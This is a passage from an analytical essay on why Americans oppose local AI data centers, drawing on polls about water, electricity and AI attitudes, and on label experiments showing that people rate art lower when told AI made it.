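The water figures are less dramatic. In July 2022, a Microsoft data center in Iowa used 11.5 million gallons of water while training an AI model, about as much as seven typical golf courses use in a month. That is about 370,000 gallons a day. The Federation of American Scientists' *Measuring and Standardizing AI’s Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts* gives a similar figure, "hundreds of thousands" of gallons a day, for a single large AI center. That month, the Iowa center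 also used roughly as much electricity as 100,000 homes. These figures are four years old, and many newer centers are much larger, though some use far less water for their size.

Seven golf courses' worth of water matters much more in a desert town than in a wet region. In *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026) think that misleading early reporting may have exaggerated the public's worries about water, but that people are right to worry about electricity. They also note that some operators who can't get enough grid power burn gas on site, which pollutes the local air.

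### How the costs reach household bills

In much of the United States, utilities buy electricity on a wholesale market. The grid operator uses the cheapest power plants first and adds more expensive ones as demand rises. The most expensive plant it needs sets the price for all of them, so a large new customer can raise what everyone pays. Some grid operators also pay plant owners in advance to be available in future years, and these payments rise when the operator expects a shortage.

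A utility may also have to build power lines and substations for a new data center. Regulators usually let utilities recover this spending from their customers, so households pay part of it unless the data center covers the full cost. According to Clark and colleagues, state governments are now asking for assurances that households won't have to pay.

A data center can also lower other people's bills. Much of the cost of running a grid is fixed, and where the grid has spare capacity, a big new customer pays part of that cost. The effect on bills therefore varies from place to place. *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, a paper on a survey experiment in Germany, says only that data centers "often raise electricity prices".

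The claim that data centers have raised electricity bills by 267% has nevertheless circulated widely. The blogger Andy Masley traces the number to a Bloomberg report on wholesale prices. It described one point on the grid, near a New York nuclear plant that had recently closed. CBS News then presented it as an increase in consumers' bills, a mistake that the fact-checking site PolitiFact later pointed out. Politicians including Senator Elizabeth Warren repeated the claim.

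A household's electricity bill can rise by a much smaller percentage than the wholesale price of power. Suppose wholesale power accounts for $40 of a $120 monthly bill, and the rest pays for power lines, maintenance and taxes. If the wholesale price rose by 267% everywhere, the bill would go up by $107, or 89%. If it rose that much at only one of the many points where the utility buys power, most customers would barely notice.

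Technology companies have promised to protect households from these costs. On March 4, 2026, several large developers joined the White House in signing the voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge, agreeing to pay for the new power generation they need. In a survey of 1,010 registered voters, the Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) found that 56% supported the pledge, but only 15% thought a voluntary promise was enough, and 61% wanted Congress to make it law. Only 9% had heard that companies had signed the pledge.

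**Phones and computers.** AI can also make consumer electronics more expensive, because data centers use the same kinds of memory chips. When data centers' demand for these chips grows faster than manufacturers can increase production, fewer are left for phones and computers.

Moving a data center to another town wouldn't help someone who objects to these prices. Pollsters have rarely asked about them. The Rainey Center's list of possible concerns about data centers, for example, includes heat, land and insecure data, but not the cost of a phone.

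### How many people oppose a data center nearby

In March, 71% of Americans told Gallup they would oppose an AI data center in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

Opposition to data centers has grown quickly. In August 2025, a poll by the energy news site Heatmap found registered voters evenly split, according to Masley. By May 2026, 71% were opposed and 21% in favor. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports 75% opposition in Heatmap's August 2026 poll. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports a rise from 49% in the spring to 61% in the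 summer.

Two other polls found much less hostility. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) describes a survey by Milltown Partners, a communications firm that advises AI companies, in which supporters slightly outnumbered opponents. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans' least favored development, poll finds* (2026) describes a poll by the consulting group Public First and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants more data centers. That poll found 46% opposed. The table also includes a June University of Virginia survey reported in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026).

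| Pollster | Date (2026) and sample | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March; 1,330 | 49% | 21% |
| Gallup | March; 1,000 | 71% | 27% |
| Milltown Partners | May; 6,872 registered voters | 34% | 38% |
| Heatmap | May; registered voters | 71% | 21% |
| National Security Institute | June; over 3,200 | 65% | under 20% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July; 1,320 | 61% | 14% |
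| Public First and ITIF | August; 2,007 | 46% | 26% |
| Heatmap | August; 2,045 registered voters | 75% | – |

Gallup found opposition to data centers 22 points higher than Annenberg did in the same month, probably because Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed the idea, and 30% did. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed in Annenberg's survey and 72% in Gallup's. Hostility to AI seems a less likely explanation for the gap, although Gallup asked about a data center "to support artificial intelligence" and Annenberg's question didn't mention AI.

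Milltown's result can't be explained by people choosing a middle answer, because slightly more of those who took a side were in favor than opposed. Milltown recruited voters from online panels and oversampled five states with data center projects, but it's not clear why either choice would produce so much support. Even in this survey, 49% wanted a temporary ban on new data centers and 16% opposed one.

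Many people don't hold these opinions firmly. When Clark and colleagues asked 2,187 people about a national ban in March, 45% said they were "not sure", the most common answer. About 10% supported both a ban at some level of government and a data center in their own county. The researchers conclude that these people didn't understand what a ban would mean. Some may instead have preferred that nobody build data centers, but wanted the tax revenue for their county if companies built them anyway.

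Local opposition has stopped many data center projects. Clark and colleagues counted at least 88 cancellations since 2021 and bans in more than 50 counties. Nearly all the bans are temporary. Amazon's Project Blue in Tucson and Google's Project Flo in Indiana both failed because of concerns about water.

Some towns want data centers. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium on data centers, but the governor vetoed it because it had no exemption for the town of Jay. Jay's paper mill had closed in 2023, and after struggling to find another use for the site, the town had approved a data center there. Jay's residents may like AI no more than other people in Maine, but they had a stronger practical reason to accept one.

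### What opponents say

In April, Gallup asked people to explain their position in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% energy. The other main categories were quality of life (22%), the cost of living (20%), pollution (16%), economic effects (14%) and negative views of AI (14%) (The Washington Times, 2026).

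Gallup also found that 13% had specific concerns about AI, such as misuse, privacy or overreliance, according to Zeale's *Gallup finds most Americans oppose building AI data centers near them*.

Commentators have used these results to claim that 14%, 27% or 41% of opponents are worried about AI, depending on how they add up the categories. Gallup could count one answer in several categories and didn't publish the overlap. The total is 14% if everyone with a specific concern about AI also expressed a negative view of it, and 27% if nobody did both. Masley gives 14% to 27% as the possible range.

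The 41% seems to be a sum that includes the 14% who mentioned economic effects. Some of these people fear that AI will take jobs, and Zeale reports that 12% of opponents mentioned jobs or AI replacing workers. But that category could also include someone who wrote that a data center creates few permanent jobs, which is a complaint about the data center rather than about AI. The 41% is correct only if every economic complaint was about AI and no one was counted in more than one of the three categories.

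The seven categories add up to 149%, so they probably overlap a lot. The true share of opponents who mentioned AI is probably between a fifth and a third. Even if it were 41%, most opponents would not have mentioned AI.

Other surveys that asked about reasons had mostly similar results. In a July Fox News poll cited by Masley, most voters who gave a primary reason for opposing data centers chose an immediate effect of the building. When Clark and colleagues asked people for their biggest environmental concern, over 45% chose electricity, 27% water use, 12% contaminated groundwater and 5% noise. Respondents couldn't choose AI because the question covered only the environment.

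The University of Virginia survey asked how much each of five factors had influenced people's judgment of a local data center: quality of life, the local economy, the environment, local resources and AI development. Close to 80% of both supporters and opponents said all five had influenced them. So AI mattered to most opponents in this survey, although most opponents in Gallup's survey never mentioned it.

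The two results are compatible, because people often agree with listed items they would not have raised themselves. When the National Security Institute asked the same people to explain their views in their own words, opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment". AI may well be secondary for many people who put water first. The count of factors doesn't measure how much each one mattered, so it can't show that AI was the main reason for anyone.

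### The case that people object to the buildings

Masley argues that the backlash is about data centers themselves and what people believe about them. He worries about the dangers of advanced AI and would have found it more satisfying if the public shared his fears. He admits that he could be wrong and that his conclusion is convenient for him, since he often writes about errors in claims about data centers.

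He first considers whether people oppose data centers to punish the technology companies. In the polling he cites, most of these companies are popular. 5% of Americans strongly disapprove of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon. For Meta it is 22%, but more people like its main product, Facebook, than dislike it. Blocking a warehouse would be an obvious way to hurt Amazon, yet its warehouses are among the most popular buildings that pollsters ask about.

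The popularity of warehouses is good evidence that opposition to data centers is not simply hatred of large technology companies. It is weaker evidence about attitudes to AI, because warehouses deliver packages that people ordered and have little to do with chatbots. Masley also acknowledges that people oppose AI data centers more than traditional ones, and says this may be because they dislike AI or because they know AI data centers tend to be much larger.

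His argument about AI relies mainly on the Gallup and Fox News results and on timing. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since 2023, yet support for data centers fell sharply within a year. He attributes the drop to years of news stories about water and electricity, some accurate and some not, followed by a surge in construction that made the issue urgent in many more places.

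Kennedy (2026), in *More Americans now say data centers are negative for the environment*, shows that people's beliefs about local harms did change during this period. Pew surveyed 8,512 adults in January and 10,548 in July and August. These are the shares who called data centers "mostly bad" for each of the following:

| Effect | January | July–August | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life for neighbors | 30% | 49% | 19 |
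| Environment | 39% | 54% | 15 |
| Household energy costs | 38% | 50% | 12 |
| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% | 9 |
| Tax revenue in the area | 12% | 21% | 9 |

The table supports Masley's explanation, but people who already disliked data centers could also have become more willing to believe bad things about them. The students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment disliked a cold teacher and then found his accent irritating. Something similar may explain why more people now think data centers are bad for tax revenue, even though tax revenue is one of the main selling points of data centers. But many states give data centers generous tax breaks, and some of these people may have learned about them.

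### The case that people object to AI

Others think that people oppose data centers out of distrust, even when they cite water use and electricity bills. On this view, data centers combine several things that many Americans already dislike, including AI, big technology companies, rich investors and new construction. They argue that opponents look for a reason to say no, and find another if a company fixes the water problem.

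Seb Wride, who leads research at Public First, makes a narrower version of this argument. In a statement quoted by Route Fifty, he said the opposition is "reflecting growing concern about AI in general" as well as worries about water and energy. A data center is one of the few parts of the AI industry that a town can refuse, and a hearing about one gives people who are uneasy about chatbots somewhere to object.

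Supporters of this view point out that data centers are less popular than facilities that do far more harm. The Washington Examiner cites a Heatmap poll in which people would rather live near a coal plant than an AI data center, even though coal plants emit dangerous pollution. But a power plant supplies electricity and a data center uses it, so someone who cares mostly about their electricity bill could reasonably prefer the coal plant for reasons unrelated to AI.

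Transmission lines are also unpopular, although they produce no smoke and help to supply power, which suggests that some people resist any large project. But general resistance to construction can't explain why data centers are so much less popular than other projects. In Public First's survey, 58% supported new housing nearby, 48% a road and 47% a solar farm, compared with 26% for a data center. Nearly half would rather leave land undeveloped than put a data center on it, even if nobody had any other use for the land.

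The best evidence that opposition to data centers is linked to AI comes from comparing people with different opinions of AI. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) found that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centers. They also tend to be more opposed to other projects, but the gap is far wider for data centers, so general pessimism doesn't fully explain it. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* found that the public supported a local data center by 36% to 32%, while people with a favorable view of AI supported one by 52% to 21%.

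These results show that attitudes to AI predict opposition, but they don't show that those attitudes cause it. A Democrat who distrusts large corporations might dislike both AI and data centers for that reason. Public First also found that resources and costs were people's main concerns when they were forced to choose, so its survey contains evidence for both sides.

Two comparisons of data centers with other buildings reach opposite conclusions. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans that measured support for each type of facility on a scale from 0 to 1. Data centers scored 0.51, below car factories at 0.57 and e-commerce warehouses at 0.61, but well above petrochemical plants at 0.37. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the survey, concluded that Americans judge data centers the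 way they judge other big industrial projects.

The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes a later experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The institute concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three facilities, but when they consider a data center, they are "passing judgment on the AI industry at large". This conclusion and Ansolabehere's could both be right for their time, because when he ran his survey, opinion was still divided and data centers had not yet become a national political issue.

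Ansolabehere also measured which beliefs best predicted support. People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support it than people who thought it would raise them. About half of that difference disappeared once he accounted for beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Beliefs about quality of life were nearly three times as important as any other belief.

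This could mean that people care most about noise, traffic and how their town would feel. But "quality of life" is so broad that it may partly measure whether someone likes the project. A person who dislikes AI could sincerely say that a data center would make life in their town worse because they don't want to drive past it every day.

### Do people who use AI mind data centers less?

If dislike of AI is the main cause of opposition to data centers, people who like AI should oppose them less. Annenberg's two surveys allow a rough test. In the summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. But 64% of nonusers opposed a local data center, as did 60% of both light and heavy users.

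Heavy users are much more optimistic about AI than other people and almost as hostile to data centers, which supports Masley. But use is only a rough measure of what people think of AI, since some people use it because their employer tells them to. Annenberg didn't publish the more direct comparison between AI optimists and pessimists. Public First and Navigator Research both made that comparison and found large differences in views of data centers.

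Clark and Halsey also got a different result. In their December 2025 survey of 2,247 registered voters, moderate and heavy users of AI were 20% more supportive of data centers than other voters. They asked the question after describing how much water and electricity a data center uses for training AI, and their sample came from YouGov's volunteer panel, so Annenberg's result probably deserves more weight.

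Annenberg also interviewed 1,241 people in both surveys, so it could measure how individuals' opinions changed. In this group, opposition to data centers rose by 12.5 points, while the share who expected AI to harm the country fell by 1.4 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the full samples, opposition to data centers rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 41% to 57% among people aged 65 and over, although neither group had become more negative about AI.

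A worsening view of AI therefore can't explain the recent rise in opposition, though it could still explain part of the earlier opposition. Someone may have disliked AI for years and begun to oppose data centers only when a developer proposed one nearby, or when the news suggested that opposing them might work. Their older dislike of AI would then help explain why they oppose data centers, even though the proposal or the news determined when they started.

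In Milltown's survey, only 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home. Axios takes this as a sign that data centers have become a stand-in for anger about AI. But the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many supporters live near one, and people can reasonably oppose a building before it goes up. Axios also cites an April Pew poll, which found that living near an existing or planned data center made little difference to people's views. If bad experiences were driving the opposition, people who live nearby should be more hostile than everyone else.

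### Can facts about data centers change people's minds?

Clark and Halsey tested whether accurate information would win over some opponents of data centers, as it should if they oppose them because they overestimate the harm. Everyone in the survey was told how much water and electricity Microsoft's Iowa center had used in a month. A random third were also told that the water would supply seven golf courses, and another third that the electricity would supply 100,000 homes or an aluminum smelter. The comparisons made little difference, and more than 60% of every group opposed a local data center.

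The experiment is a weak test of whether reassurance works, because the comparisons were not especially reassuring. Comparing water use to that of golf courses may make it seem trivial, but 100,000 homes sounds like a lot of electricity. Everyone also heard the large raw numbers first. Still, the experiment suggests that a lack of context is not the main problem.

Results shared by the blogger Cremieux also suggest that arguments about costs and benefits change few minds, since they raised support by only a few percentage points. People's real objection may be to something else, or they may not believe the arguments. Jarrett Catlin, an adviser at the technology trade group TechNet, said during an ITIF webinar that the industry still has to work out how to convince the public that it will keep its promises on power and water, according to Route Fifty.

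The Rainey Center reached a far more optimistic conclusion. It told voters that many data centers fill their cooling systems once and reuse the water for up to ten years, then asked whether this changed their view. It reported that support swung "by a net +31 points". Masley cited a result like this as evidence that people stop objecting once they learn the facts about water, but withdrew the point after a reader explained what the number meant.

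The Rainey Center got the 31 points by subtracting the 6% who said they had become less supportive from the 37% who said they had become more supportive. A strong opponent who became slightly less opposed would count among the 37%, so the result doesn't show how many people changed sides. The poll also had no comparison group that didn't hear about the water. People may say a favorable statement moved them because they want to be polite, or because the question makes clear which answer the pollster expects.

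Changing the terms of a project seems to affect public support more than describing its benefits. Climate Power (2026), a group that campaigns for clean energy, found net opposition of 16 points to data centers powered by fossil fuels and net support of 25 points for those powered by clean energy. When Public First asked people to choose between hypothetical data centers, water use mattered most to them, ahead of the number of permanent jobs. Both results suggest that many people care about the harms they mention.

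Rules about AI can also affect opposition to data centers. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. It found that 57% wanted to keep a data center out of their community when it came without AI-specific rules, compared with 38% when safety rules were attached. The institute campaigns for AI regulation and had a clear interest in this result, just as Climate Power did in its own. Still, some opponents evidently have AI in mind, whether or not they would bring it up themselves.

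The National Security Institute asked the 2,642 people in its survey who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would win their support. The median answer was $10,000, though it was higher among richer people, reaching $50,000 for those with household incomes above $150,000. Of all those asked, 22% wanted more than $1 million.

Money could seemingly outweigh most of these people's objections, as we would expect if they were worried about bills or property values. The 22% are harder to interpret. Some may have a moral objection that no payment could overcome, but others may fear for their children's health, or may have named an absurd sum to show they resented the question.

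### Why neither explanation is human exceptionalism

Masley and his opponents disagree about whether water and power are people's real reasons for opposing data centers, but neither side thinks people oppose them because they believe some things belong to humans alone. A person who distrusts AI companies, fears for their job or wants AI to slow down has a practical objection, even if they talk about water instead. So even if the complaint about water is a pretext, the real reason need not be human exceptionalism.

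The answers to Gallup's open question about AI support the same conclusion. Misuse and privacy are practical concerns, and the worry about relying on AI too much is about human decline. Some of the 14% with negative views of AI may believe that machines should not write or make art, but the published categories don't show how many. The voters who accepted a data center once it came with safety rules either didn't object to the existence of AI or didn't object strongly enough to keep the data center out of their town.

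The speed of the change also makes human exceptionalism an unlikely cause. Opposition in Annenberg's surveys rose by 12 points in about four months, and so many people probably didn't change their minds about the nature of human beings in that time. An existing belief could have become more relevant to them, but news about data centers was mostly about water, electricity and money.

A data center is also a poor target for an objection to the nature of AI, because the same building can serve many purposes. The Rainey Center found that 60% of voters supported building data centers to keep email storage free, and that support fell when it linked the centers to AI. People also distinguish between uses of AI. In Annenberg's surveys, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16% expected a negative one. For the creative arts, 22% expected a positive effect and 43% a negative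 one.

A pollster could therefore describe two data centers that use the same land, water and power, one to find new drugs and one to generate films and songs. If people were much more hostile to the second, their electricity bills couldn't explain the difference. It could still come from sympathy for musicians who would lose work, or from a feeling that medicine is worth the trouble and more films are not.

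## Experiments that change only the label

Psychologists can test whether people judge a work differently because they think a machine made it. They show people identical pictures, poems or songs, tell some that a person made the work and others that AI did, and compare the ratings. These label experiments are the most direct evidence for human exceptionalism. It is harder to tell from them why people rate AI work lower, because the word "AI" can also remind people of lost jobs and stolen pictures.

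### How a label experiment works

Suppose researchers randomly assign 200 people to two groups and show everyone the same painting. They tell the first group that an artist painted it and the second that an AI program generated it. Everyone then rates it from 1 to 7. If the average is 5.2 in the first group and 4.9 in the second, the AI label lowered the average rating by 0.3 points compared with the human label.

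The gap can't come from the quality of the painting, because both groups saw the same one, with the same flaws. It is also unlikely to come from differences between the participants, since random assignment spreads art lovers and AI critics roughly evenly between the groups.

Many researchers instead show each person a series of works, some with a human label and some with an AI label. This needs fewer participants, but people who see both labels may guess what the study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want.

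Zhang, Huang and colleagues used this design in the first of the five main experiments in *Will people embrace AI art?*. They asked 60 people in China to rate 80 AI-generated paintings. Half were labelled "Created by AI" and half with an invented artist's name. Every participant saw the same label on a given painting, so one half could have been better by chance. To check, the researchers had 62 other people rate the paintings without labels, and the two halves scored about the same. With labels, participants liked the "human" paintings more and found them more creative, beautiful and refined.

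### The first experiments

Horton, White and Iyengar ran their first two label experiments in 2017 and 2018, before most people had heard of image generators, and their last in 2023 (*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*). Nearly 3,000 people took part in the six experiments and consistently valued a work less when it was labeled as AI-made, according to Nautilus' *We're Biased Against AI-Made Art*.

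The early dates matter because in 2017 hardly any illustrators had lost commissions to an image generator, and the lawsuits over training data were years away. People who rated AI art lower then probably weren't thinking of either, though they may have worried about automation in general.

*Humans versus AI*, a 2023 paper by Bellaiche and colleagues, examined possible reasons for the gap. In its second study, participants also rated how much effort each picture had taken and how much of a story it told. These ratings affected how much the label changed participants' liking for a picture and their sense of its beauty. The label's effect on judgments of profundity and worth depended instead on whether participants had a positive attitude to AI.

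In their 2023 study, "Defending humankind", Kobe Millet, Guanzhong Du and two colleagues tested human exceptionalism by measuring how strongly participants believed that creativity is uniquely human. In UBC News' *People dislike AI art because it threatens their humanity* (2023), Du describes "a very pervasive bias" in which people find art more creative and more awe-inspiring when it is labeled as human-made. The gap was larger among people who believed more strongly that creativity is uniquely human.

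The strongest support for human exceptionalism in the label experiments is that a belief in human uniqueness predicts how much the label matters. However, the researchers could not assign this belief at random, so something that tends to accompany it could be responsible. One possibility is a negative attitude to AI in general, since Zhang and colleagues found a larger gap among people whose attitude was more negative.

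Part of the result may also come from how people define creativity. Someone who thinks only humans can be creative will give a machine's painting a low score for creativity even if they feel no hostility to the machine. This explanation fits the lower awe scores less well, since people can be awed by a canyon that nobody created.

### How large the gap is now

More recent research has confirmed the gap, but it is usually modest. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025), Alwin de Rooij's meta-analysis of many experiments, found that the AI label had a small negative effect on people's feelings about a work, including how much they liked it, and on how they saw basic features such as color. It had a moderate negative effect on judgments about meaning, such as how profound or creative the work was.

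Psychologists usually call an effect small when it is about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary from person to person. At that size, a random person who saw the human label would give a higher rating than a random person who saw the AI label about 56% of the time. For a moderate effect of half a standard deviation, it is about 64%.

The gap also varies widely. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep*, reports that it was larger among older people and in online experiments, and quotes de Rooij as saying that in some settings it "nearly disappears". De Rooij compares the bias to nineteenth-century anxiety about photography and thinks it may also fade. The finding about age seems to conflict with Gallup's polls, which show that young Americans are now unusually hostile to AI. But the meta-analysis covers experiments published up to September 2024, and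 much of the decline in young people's opinion of AI came later. Young people may also dislike AI for reasons that have little effect on how they rate a picture.

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran the largest set of experiments on creative writing, testing 27,491 people in 16 experiments. The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school. A reduction of that size would take a story's score from 5 out of 7 to about 4.7.

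*People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes the researchers' many attempts to remove the penalty. They tested poetry and prose, first-person and third-person narrators, and stories about aliens and robots. They also asked some readers to judge logic and coherence instead of artistry. None of this reliably reduced the penalty. Even prize-winning stories by human authors scored lower when readers thought AI had written them.

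*Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which people liked classical excerpts less if they thought AI had composed them, but the AI label did not consistently lower their liking for electronic music. Neither practical grievances nor human exceptionalism easily explains this difference. Electronic musicians can lose work to AI or have their recordings copied just as classical composers can, and a belief that music belongs to humans should apply to both genres. Listeners may just be used to machines in electronic music.

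Zhang and colleagues asked 102 people to rate the novelty and usefulness of scientific ideas for using new materials, such as making belts from a flexible resin. The label made no detectable difference. The usefulness results were about five times as likely if the label had no effect as if it had one. The novelty results were only about twice as likely, so a small effect on novelty remains possible. Still, people evidently don't mark down everything they think a machine produced. They may feel that art belongs to humans in a way that uses for resin do not, or they may find it easier to judge a practical idea without considering where it came from.

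### Effort

People often value things more when they think someone worked hard on them, and a picture that a program made in seconds seems to involve little work. People could therefore rate AI art lower without believing that humans are unique, since they should also rate a human artist's work lower if it seemed to take little effort. Bellaiche and colleagues describe earlier research in which people judged computer-made art less harshly after watching videos of robots physically producing it.

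Zhang and colleagues tested whether effort affects how people rate AI art. They told 60 people about a fictional AI model called SuperPainter, which had supposedly taken four years to develop and spent 30 to 40 minutes on each picture. Participants rated paintings that they thought came from human artists, ordinary AI or SuperPainter. They rated SuperPainter's work as more creative, beautiful and refined than ordinary AI's, but didn't like it significantly more. The human paintings got the highest ratings on every measure.

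The experiment doesn't isolate effort, because SuperPainter also sounded more advanced and had cost 500 million yuan. People may have expected better pictures from it. The remaining preference for human artists also doesn't prove that people care about humanity itself. Participants still thought the humans had worked hardest, so effort could explain that preference.

### Authenticity and intention

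Raj and colleagues found that authenticity best explained the penalty in their experiments. Readers thought a story was less authentic when they believed AI had written it, and those who found it less authentic gave it lower ratings. After controlling for authenticity, the researchers could no longer detect an effect of the label.

This kind of analysis can mistake a result for a cause. A reader who already dislikes a story may call it inauthentic for that reason, just as students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment disliked a teacher's accent because he acted cold. "Inauthentic" is also vague. A story could seem inauthentic because nobody lived through anything like it, which is close to human exceptionalism, or because it reads like an imitation of better stories.

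Wu and Holmes, researchers at Stanford University and Reed College, played people music labeled as composed by either a human or AI. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* reports that listeners imagined fewer and less engaging stories when they thought AI had composed a piece, regardless of who had actually composed it. The researchers think this is because people believed the AI was not trying to communicate anything. People who complain about AI slop similarly say that no one meant anything by it.

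If people look for less meaning in AI art, helping them find some should narrow the gap in liking. *Where does the bias begin?*, a 2026 paper reporting three experiments, found that cues that helped viewers interpret the artworks did narrow it. The cues also raised viewers' interest in the art as a whole by more than the AI label lowered it. Some of the gap therefore seems to come from how people approach AI art, and it can shrink even when they still believe a machine made the work.

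Telling people that a human was involved doesn't necessarily improve their judgments, though. Raj and colleagues found that readers who were told a person had written a story using AI as a tool judged it as harshly as a story by AI alone. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that Horton and colleagues also found that people marked down art when AI had only assisted a human. A person who uses AI to tell a story still intends to tell one, so a lack of intention can't fully explain the harsh judgments. Readers may have suspected that the person did little of the work.

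Another possible cause is that people feel tricked when they learn that a moving poem came from a chatbot. This can't explain the penalty in Raj and colleagues' experiments, where readers were told the story's supposed author before rating it. It could matter when people learn the source after judging the work. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites an experiment in which people rated an image without knowing who made it, then rated it lower after learning that it was made by AI.

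### Jobs and training data

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether job losses affect how people judge AI art. They asked 120 people to help an illustration company evaluate an AI model. They told half of them that the company wanted the model to assist its artists, and the other half that it would consider cutting artists' jobs if the model did well. In each of 40 rounds, participants chose between a painting labeled as an employee's work and one labeled as AI's.

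People who had heard about the possible job cuts chose the AI paintings much less often. The difference was more than a standard deviation, far larger than the usual effect of a label. They were also less likely to call the AI paintings more creative, beautiful or refined. A practical grievance can therefore change even judgments that seem purely about art.

The researchers interpret this as a response to an "existential threat" from AI. Sympathy for the artists is at least as good an explanation, since the instructions were about layoffs at one company. Participants also knew that favoring the AI could lead to people losing their jobs, so some may have chosen the human paintings to protect the artists, whatever they thought of the pictures.

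Even the group that heard nothing about job cuts chose the human paintings more often than the AI ones, so something other than the announced layoffs must explain that preference. They may have been acting on a belief about art, or they may have doubted that a company with a good AI model would keep paying its illustrators.

Many experiments may unintentionally bring such worries to mind. De Rooij notes that researchers often present AI as an independent artist, although real artists mostly use it as a tool or material. He thinks this makes people imagine machines replacing artists, so the experiments may exaggerate how negatively people would react in real life.

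**Training data.** Ionela Bara, a researcher at ETH Zurich who studies how people respond to art, showed 100 people AI-generated images in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla (*People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*, Scientific American). Half also read a short explanation that the AI had learned from a large set of art images and descriptions, which could include artists' names. Those who read it found the images less morally acceptable than the other half did, especially when someone used them to earn money or artistic acclaim.

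Bara's article says the explanation did not change how appealing people found the images, but the abstract of the study, *AI Contextual Information Shapes Moral and Aesthetic Judgements of AI-Generated Visual Art*, says the explanation also reduced their appeal where money or artistic status was involved. The two accounts agree about the moral judgments, which are more relevant here.

The explanation made people more critical without mentioning any harm, which fits a rights-based objection to using artists' work. But it didn't mention consent or payment either. Some readers may have objected because they assumed the artists hadn't agreed, and others because recombining old pictures didn't seem like real art. Researchers could start to separate these reasons by telling some participants that every artist had agreed and been paid.

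### Does AI threaten people's sense of being special?

Someone can believe that creativity is uniquely human without feeling threatened by AI art, and the feeling of threat is harder to demonstrate than the belief. Millet's study is often taken as evidence of both, and the headline on UBC's news story says AI art "threatens their humanity".

Dolese (2026), in *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, offers a detailed theory of how such a threat might work, but reports no new experiments. Dolese argues that people expect art to come from a human spark of insight, together with effort and intention. When they can't trace a work to such a process, they may become angry that it breaks their expectations about authorship. They may also feel "ontological unease" because a machine has imitated something they thought only humans could do. Dolese accepts that copyright and jobs matter, but thinks they don't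 explain the full range of reactions.

Raj and colleagues' results offer little support for the idea that people mark AI down to defend human uniqueness. In two of their experiments, they measured whether readers felt AI threatened their identity, and this did not explain the lower ratings. They also had some people read about AI's impressive intellectual or emotional abilities before judging a story. If the idea were right, this should have made them harsher, but it had no detectable effect. Describing the AI in human terms, with a name and a gender, increased the penalty in one experiment but not in three later ones.

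Bara and colleagues used a quick-association test to look for an immediate aversion to AI art. Participants saw paintings with pairs of labels, such as "AI art" and "bad", and had to react quickly when the pictures and labels matched. People who link AI art with badness should find some pairs easier than others. The researchers found no strong tendency to make this link, and Bara concludes that people learn moral resistance to AI art over time. This counts somewhat against Inzlicht's view that critics are rationalizing a gut intuition. But each of Bara's experiments had only 100 participants, so this one could have missed a weak aversion. People who strongly oppose AI may also differ from the average participant.

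### Preferring human work without disliking AI work

A gap between the scores for two labels doesn't show which label caused it. In the example of the 200 people, the painting scored 5.2 with a human label and 4.9 with an AI label. If a third group saw it with no label and also gave it 4.9, the whole gap would be a bonus for the human artist. If the third group gave it 5.2, the whole gap would be a penalty for AI.

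Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, made this comparison with advertisements and other persuasive writing. People rated the same text more highly when they knew a human expert had written it, but knowing that AI was involved did not lower their ratings.

Horton and colleagues also found that AI can make human work look better by comparison. When people first considered art that AI had made alone, they gave a human artist more credit for work the artist had made with AI. A similar effect could benefit artists who don't use AI, just as factory-made chairs may have made people value handmade ones more.

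It isn't clear how much of the overall gap is a bonus for work labeled human and how much is a penalty for work labeled AI. De Rooij's meta-analysis combines experiments that compared AI labels with human labels and experiments that compared them with no label, so its averages don't separate the two effects. This matters because a bonus for human work is a mild form of human exceptionalism that need not involve any objection to AI.

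### Ratings and opposition

People can oppose AI art without thinking it is bad. In early 2025 Christie's auctioned a collection of AI-generated works for more than $700,000, above its estimates. More than 6,000 artists protested that developers had trained the models on copyrighted images without consent, an objection that does not depend on how good the pictures are.

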